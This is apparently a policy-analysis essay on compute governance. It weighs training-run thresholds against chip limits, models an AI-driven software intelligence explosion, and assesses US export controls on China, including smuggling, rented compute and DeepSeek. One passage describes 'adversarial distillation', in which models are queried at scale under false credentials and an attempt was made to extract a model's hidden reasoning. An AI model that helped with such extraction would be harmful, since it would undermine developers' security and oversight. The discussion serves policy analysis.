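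OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time, because larger models are slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and any further growth would need a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or practice tasks prevented this.

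OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This matches Epoch AI's expectation, although OpenAI hasn't published the run's compute in FLOP. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

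Ord's argument about deployment assumed that pretraining stalls at about the level of GPT-4, or GPT-5 in the revised version. That hasn't happened. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, even GPT-4.5, which many people took as a sign of the stall, did at least as well as earlier trends predicted. Developers had found cheaper gains outside pretraining.

Forecasts based on pretraining can still be wrong about how much compute the best models use. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over the same period. A forecaster who assumed that the best models kept pace with the largest runs would have greatly overestimated their training compute, even though capabilities kept improving.

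In the formula E = C × A, reasoning techniques appear as a jump in A. If they cut the pretraining needed tenfold, that equalled about 1.8 years of growth in C at 3.6-fold a year. A government that froze pretraining runs in late 2024 could have seen capabilities rise for another year or two and concluded that the freeze had failed. Extrapolating the jump would also be a mistake, because much of it came from scaling up a stage of training that had been very small. Forecasters would do better to count pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference separately, and to allow for diminishing returns in each.

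### Inference needs chips too

Defenders of compute controls reply that reasoning models move compute from one use to another. A developer without enough chips can't run many copies, let them think for long or do much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so chips already limit how much people use these models.

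Restricting total chips reduces both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for running copies. Doubling either amount doubles the developer's output, so doubling both would quadruple it, and halving both by halving the developer's chips would cut output to a quarter. Epoch AI warns that training and inference compute can be exchanged for each other only within a limited range.

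The table compares a tenfold cut in the permitted size of training runs with a tenfold cut in all of a developer's compute. In both cases, the developer trains a model with a tenth of the compute and makes up the difference with longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply less compute per answer, and therefore more answers, than Ord's rule does. Both estimates assume that the gains from longer reasoning don't plateau and that model size follows the Chinchilla relation to compute.

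| | Training runs cut tenfold | All chips cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available for inference | Unchanged | 10% |
| Compute needed per answer of the old quality | 4.5 to 8.5 times as much | 4.5 to 8.5 times as much |
| Answers of the old quality it can supply | 12% to 22% | 1.2% to 2.2% |

Thresholds and caps on single training runs become less effective because a developer can partly get around them with chips it is still free to use. They weaken most against a developer that needs only a few answers from its model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a separate limit on post-training, which would prevent some of this workaround. Limits on total chips remain as effective, and may become more so, when the aim is to slow the leading developers or restrict how widely a rival can use AI. They would also reduce the number of AI systems a developer could put to work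 on research.

Ord expects export controls and monitoring to become less effective at stopping AI from spreading, because inference can run in many smaller data centres, whereas training benefits from having all the chips in one place. This is mostly a problem of enforcement. A thousand sites with 100 chips each have as many chips as one site with 100,000, but a government would have a much harder time finding them. A limit on the chips a company owns would also do little if the company could rent more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers use well under half of the world's supply, so there may be plenty to rent.

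How a government measures chip capacity also matters. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The same limit in FLOP would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

No plausible limit on total chips would stop somebody from running a single copy of a model they already have. A model with a trillion parameters, Ord's rough figure for GPT-4's generation, takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 could hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers could hold it with some memory left for running it. Even a model ten times as large would fit on about 125 chips, whereas OpenAI probably used at least 40,000 to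 train GPT-4.5.

The number also falls quickly for a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. The gap may be wider on long or unfamiliar tasks, where small models tend to do worse. But once a developer releases such a model, anyone with a good gaming computer can run it on one problem for weeks.

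## Does compute matter more or less once AI systems do AI research?

When people do all the research at an AI company, a government that restricts the company's chips limits its experiments and training runs but leaves its research staff in place. AI systems that do research are copies of a trained model, and each copy needs chips to run. Once these systems do most of the research, restricting chips reduces both the number of researchers and the experiments they can run.

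But better methods also let the same chips run more copies of an AI system, and those copies can then find still better methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this loop could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of chips were frozen.

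Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers. Even with a tenth of the chips, a developer could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

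### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whether so many researchers would be useful depends on how well they can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, η. If experiments become 1% cheaper relative to labour, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of experiments to labour by η%. When η is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. A standard formula, with equal weights for simplicity, is

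$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\frac{\eta-1}{\eta}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\eta-1}{\eta}}\right)^{\frac{\eta}{\eta-1}}$$

X is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is the resulting research effort. (At η = 1 the formula becomes the square root of X times L.) Suppose X stays at 1 while AI systems multiply L. Research effort then grows by these factors:

| Growth in research labour | η = 0.5 | η = 0.83 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
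|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

At η = 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort, because they end up waiting for experiments. At η = 2, they can largely do without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put such a formula into the research equation that earlier governed A:

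$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} F^{\lambda}$$

With a fixed number of chips running AI researchers, L grows in proportion to A. If η is above 1, F eventually does too, and progress accelerates as long as λ is larger than β, meaning that research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If η is 1 and the weights are equal, F grows only with the square root of A, so progress accelerates only if λ is more than twice β. If η is below 1, F reaches a ceiling, and progress slows unless β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because it would mean that ideas get easier to find as methods improve, and a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an acceleration by themselves.

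The same equation gives a less familiar result for cuts. Here is how much research effort remains after a tenfold cut in all of a developer's chips:

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| AI systems do the research | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After full automation, the elasticity η doesn't affect what a cut in chips does, because the cut reduces researchers and experiments in the same proportion. A k-fold cut makes every later improvement in A take k^λ times as long. With a tenfold cut, an acceleration that would have taken one year takes ten if λ is 1, and about three if λ is 0.5 because many researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Those are delays of nine years and about two, compared with the one year that the simple formula gave. Automation therefore makes a cut in chips more powerful, though it may make a freeze almost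 useless.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate η from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards compute, and they did. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for η.

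The second version of the calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the developer's largest training runs. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of each such experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Yet staff accounted for a shrinking share of spending. A company that devotes more of its budget to something whose price is rising probably can't do without it. This version estimates η at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

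Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this assumption keeps that number constant throughout the data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

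The first estimate is also shaky. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Taking the size of training runs into account also changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

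Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think that a software-driven acceleration would be impossible if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Tom Davidson answers the bottleneck objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research with equal weights, this estimate implies that progress could never exceed about six times today's pace without more chips. Economists' estimates for the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

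Davidson finds the lower limits hard to believe. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could improve every part of the system, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early, while washing-machine factories have few comparable options. He considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects η to lie between 0.83 and 1.

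This rests on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, informed by conversations with AI researchers. It also depends on the weights in the formula. Lowering compute's weight from 50% to 30% raises the sixfold limit to about twentyfold with no change in η. So someone could share Davidson's intuition about the limits and still believe that labour and compute are fairly strong complements.

Another of his arguments matters more because it would make η irrelevant. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If those experiments are as useful as before, X in the formula grows in proportion to A, as L does, and research effort does too, whatever the elasticity.

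One reply is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, and the frontier moves. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more effective by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Davidson answers, as he does in objecting to Josephson, that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though runs near the frontier have become rarer. But he counts the runs that the whole world's chips could support, and a leading developer may have kept enough chips for the experiments it needed.

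He also objects to taking the elasticity from other industries. Most studies cover the short run, before companies have reorganised to use their new mix of labour and equipment, whereas AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days. The studies also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. A survey of eight AI researchers is weak evidence, but it does concern the right industry. Their median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

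Finally, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold in these studies, while automation could multiply labour by many thousands. This is a reason to distrust the low estimates of η, but it isn't evidence that η is high.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages, though it may later. With a thousand times today's labour, research effort would increase 32-fold at an η of 1 but only tenfold at an η of 0.83, so the compute bottleneck would matter sooner than his conclusion suggests. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that growth would take five years.

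### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already improve AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips, researchers or data. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the common scale that Ho and colleagues developed. The loop sustains itself if

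$$\frac{g_A}{g_F} \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here g_A and g_F are the yearly growth rates, in logarithms, of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Their ratio is the amount of algorithmic progress that a given increase in effort produces. u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1, so u has to exceed about 15%.

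The estimate of the actual value starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that the company's models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

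The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is the staff's own estimate. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity. Both problems would put the true value further below the threshold. OpenAI's use of AI systems also suggests a lower value. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, each unit of effort is producing less.

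Other changes would reverse the conclusion. The threshold falls to 9% if algorithmic efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, and to 7% if it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess. The inputs aren't independent, so changing only one shows just how sensitive the result is to it. But a calculation that depends on threefold progress can't settle the question when serious estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold. The 9% gain per point is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, enough to pass the original threshold.

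An acceleration could also end quickly. AI systems may be much better at speeding up code than at inventing new designs, and once they have found most of the easy savings, the rest of the process limits how fast research can go. METR tested agents on making the training of a small language model faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while additional spending on human labour kept producing gains. The agents' results come from a single run. If the pattern holds more widely, using chips to run additional AI researchers currently adds little to progress.

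Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to include money. More capable systems earn more, and the company can spend the revenue on chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. This spending adds to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone couldn't sustain the acceleration. Restricting chip purchases would break this larger loop but not the software loop within it. Compute controls could therefore be useful before software progress becomes self-sustaining.

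In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much of that work a given number of chips can support. Both have to improve quickly. If AI systems can do only some of the tasks, however efficiently, the others hold research back. If they can do more tasks but run no more efficiently, the developer has to spread the same computing capacity over more work.

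For both the share of tasks and efficiency, Tadepalli measures how many times the quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, adjusting for how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest. An acceleration requires both numbers to be above 1. The number for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above 1, because METR's time horizons have grown so fast. The number for efficiency is only 1.07. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both numbers were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the result is too high if experiments are a bottleneck. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems become better than people at choosing research directions, which could make the result too low.

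### The developers' own figures

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more useful, since writing code is only part of research. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. But as Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks people still do.

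Those remaining tasks limit how much AI can speed up research. If the 26% automation figure is taken at face value and every task is needed in fixed proportion, even unlimited AI labour could speed up research by at most 1.35 times. With the milder complementarity between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 2.2 times. At 90% automation, the two limits would be 10 times and about 370 times. The need for human labour can therefore obscure whether compute is scarce or plentiful until automation is well advanced, after which chips could quite suddenly become the limit.

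OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding agents' share of research compute shows that the company was moving chips into AI labour on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much faster its research became either. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

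Better data would help more than better models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

### Before automation or after it?

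If labour can replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, a limit on chips has to come before automation. A developer whose chips were frozen afterwards would still have a huge research workforce, which would grow as its methods improved. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values lasted and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. An estimate from computer chess is 0.83, which would mean that progress slows instead.

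Cutting compute during the acceleration could still slow it, but a government would have to take chips away or switch them off, and it might not have much time. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software-driven acceleration would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Tadepalli's result is also a reason to act early on chips, because his model has no experiment bottleneck that would make a later freeze effective. He suggests limiting improvements in efficiency instead.

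If labour and experiments are strong complements, limits on compute have more effect after automation. AI labour becomes plentiful and experiments become the scarce input, so research effort rises and falls with the chips available to run experiments. A government could then let automation happen and still slow progress by freezing compute. It would have to accept the initial jump, which could be only twofold at an η of 0.5 but as much as 32-fold at 0.83.

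Davidson's preferred range, between 0.83 and 1, therefore has nearly the same practical implication as a high elasticity. Compute would eventually become the bottleneck, but perhaps only after AI systems had become far more capable than today's. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests there was still time to act in September 2026, but it doesn't show how much. Waiting until after automation is reasonable only if η is well below 1. The only estimate from AI companies that is clearly that low assumes a constant supply of frontier-sized experiments.

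## What have chip export controls on China achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the only attempt so far to hold back a large AI industry by limiting its compute, so it is the main real-world test of whether limiting a country's compute limits its AI capabilities. The controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute matters more for judging them than how fast the most advanced AI improves.

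For most of that time, Chinese companies could still legally buy useful chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The 2022 rule set limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100. The US closed this loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it suits inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US began requiring a licence to export them in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the US eased this restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

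Other controls limit what China can make. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

### What should the controls have done?

The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. At the corrected growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, the delay formula gives a lag of 14 months for a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimated a lag of about 13 months. Across dozens of tests, however, the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind.

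So the formula seems to predict twice the actual lag, but both of its inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of only seven. Algorithmic progress may also be faster than threefold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found. The table shows the predicted lag if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

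| American advantage in compute | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 14 months | 11 months |

The lowest prediction is close to the actual lag of six and a half months. Even that prediction may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts towards neither China nor the US. The lag is therefore weak evidence against the compute-centric view.

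Chinese companies would probably have trailed even without the controls, so the lag also doesn't measure what the controls achieved. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Some of that difference exists because Chinese companies have less money to spend. If China would have had a quarter of America's compute without controls, instead of a sixteenth, the controls would account for seven of the 14 predicted months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much compute China would have had, so any estimate of the controls' share of the lag is mostly guesswork.

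### How many chips got through anyway?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined peak computing speed of 660,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's median estimate (the 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, and roughly a third of China's total.

To get this figure, Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. Most of the allegations remain unproven.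 Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, and arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, and got 700,000. The similarity of the two estimates is reassuring, but the total depends heavily on the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 80%.

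The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, attributes a smaller share of China's compute to smuggling, about a fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. It attributes nearly a quarter to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI counts only chips inside China, while the institute includes rented ones. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad. Adding these to Epoch AI's total lowers the smuggled share from a third to under a quarter.

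The institute's total is also more recent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of its study, gives 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million accessed remotely. Smuggled chips make up a fifth of that total, or about 900,000, so the institute's lower percentage represents more chips than Epoch AI's median.

| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Smuggled | Rented abroad |
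|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 1.9 million | about a third | not counted |
| The same, plus ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips | 2.9 million | 23% | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 16% | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | about 20% | 22% |

ChinaTalk considers its estimate of rented chips, 600,000 to 1.8 million, the most uncertain part of its calculation. By November, it had revised its model, lowering the rented share from more than a third to about a fifth.

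If the institute is right, smuggling and renting gave China about 1.8 times the compute it would otherwise have had. By the delay formula, closing both routes would have put Chinese developers only three months further behind. The effect on the largest training runs could be greater, because these routes supply the best chips. But even if the two routes supplied two thirds of the compute that China can use for frontier training, closing them would add less than six months to the delay.

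Enforcement can work when governments try. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for exporting AI chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have moved some of that trade elsewhere.

### What did DeepSeek show?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as capable as OpenAI's o1. Many reports said DeepSeek had trained it for about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many commentators, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, concluded that export controls had failed.

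The reported cost, more precisely $5.6 million, was for V3, which DeepSeek later turned into R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, staff, and the further training that produced R1. It is a reasonable estimate of what repeating the final run would cost someone who already knows exactly what to do.

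DeepSeek's V3 was more efficient than the trend predicted, but not by much. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by a widely used estimate. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used roughly that much and was better than the original GPT-4. A compute-centric forecaster could still have expected somebody to train such a model with about that much compute.

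DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. The run used about 2,000 of them for two months, less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 that Chinese customers bought while sales were legal. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 rule left a large gap and that good engineers can work around slow links between chips. It provides little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without good chips.

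Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficient methods and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expects China to remain a fast follower, because advancing the frontier takes more compute each year while matching an older model takes less. If he is right, we should expect a model like R1 even if the controls are working. That is plausible, but a fast follower may still be a problem for a government worried about what the models can do.

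### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. It may explain more of the gap between predicted and actual lag than efficient engineering does. Developers routinely distil their own models, or other developers' models with permission. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distilling models at scale, without authorisation, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Methods include using false credentials and evading bans on users in certain countries.

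American developers say this is happening on a large scale. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic also accused two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, in September 2026. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

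Moonshot denied that distillation was behind the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design. China has rejected the broader American accusation, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports denials from several other leading laboratories. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse, can see who sends them messages but not what the senders do with the answers.

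The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between Chinese and American models, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. This fits the formula, in which reducing a 16-fold disadvantage to fourfold halves the lag. But halving the predicted lag of 13 months removes six and a half months, which is the entire difference between the predicted and actual lag. Talented staff, methods learned from published papers, and errors in the compute estimates would then explain none of the difference, so half seems more like an upper limit.

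Distillation also makes followers depend on someone else's compute, so it can keep them close behind the leader but is unlikely to put them ahead. Limiting chips does little to prevent distillation, because developers' security determines who can query their models at scale, though followers still need chips to train and run their own models.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of China's lag behind the US in AI differ partly because they measure different things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. Most published estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so estimating it requires a forecast.

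Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to compare Chinese models with American ones, and open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model, are closed. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed frontier models on cyber tasks.

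| Published | What it compares | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | Open with closed models since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026, AISI | Two Chinese open models with closed models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Open with closed models | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

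Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is probably the October comparison, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists as a finding about cyber capabilities. If so, it doesn't show that the four-month gap on the broader index had widened.

AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. The October result is higher, but the two organisations used different tests and models. The table shows no clear trend since the controls began, and an average of gaps ranging from four to 14 months can't show a change of a month or two.

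Backward-looking measures are also slow to show the effect of a new restriction, because a Chinese model released this month depends on the chips its developer had several months ago. Release dates add another distortion, because China appears to be catching up when an American company finishes a strong model but doesn't release it.

### Did the controls help Huawei?

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls have failed by their own standard. The aim was to preserve America's technological lead, and making some chips harder to buy was only a means to that. Five years ago, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and developers there wrote their software for its chips. Since then, uncertainty about supply has led Chinese companies to invest in alternatives, with Huawei gaining most. Castro accepts that the controls delayed projects and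 raised costs. He thinks these costs are small beside the long-term cost of creating a self-sufficient competitor. (Castro heads a think-tank whose supporters include corporations, as his article discloses.)

Market shares support his view. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to a Chinese broker cited by the Hindustan Times. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

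But a larger market share can still mean little compute, especially when Nvidia has left the market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about how many chips it can make.

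Memory is one of the main obstacles. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has started making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't produce the most advanced chips, largely because it can't buy the best chipmaking machines. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest data centres and estimated that it has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the largest American one.

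Denying Chinese companies Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers and revenue, but denying Huawei chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips it can supply. So far, the controls have given Huawei more demand than it can meet. Castro's argument becomes much stronger if China finds a way round the machine and memory controls.

It is also unclear how much of China's push for self-sufficiency in chips the controls caused. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support for semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. That support began eight years before the first AI chip controls. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 suggests that it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. But the controls probably made private companies more willing to cooperate, because a company like Alibaba previously had little commercial reason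 to choose a slower domestic chip.

Another criticism is that the controls restrict the wrong thing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that efficient open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI without the best hardware and collect industrial data in the process. Controls on training compute could then succeed and still leave China with an advantage in factories. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise wrote that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in being first to build AI that matches people. To slow this kind of progress, a government would have to restrict inference too, probably even on modest models.

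### Did they work as far as anyone enforced them?

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers stayed close mainly by getting around them. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes Chinese progress to talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls on its rivals, so its opinion is weaker evidence than what Chinese companies say and do.

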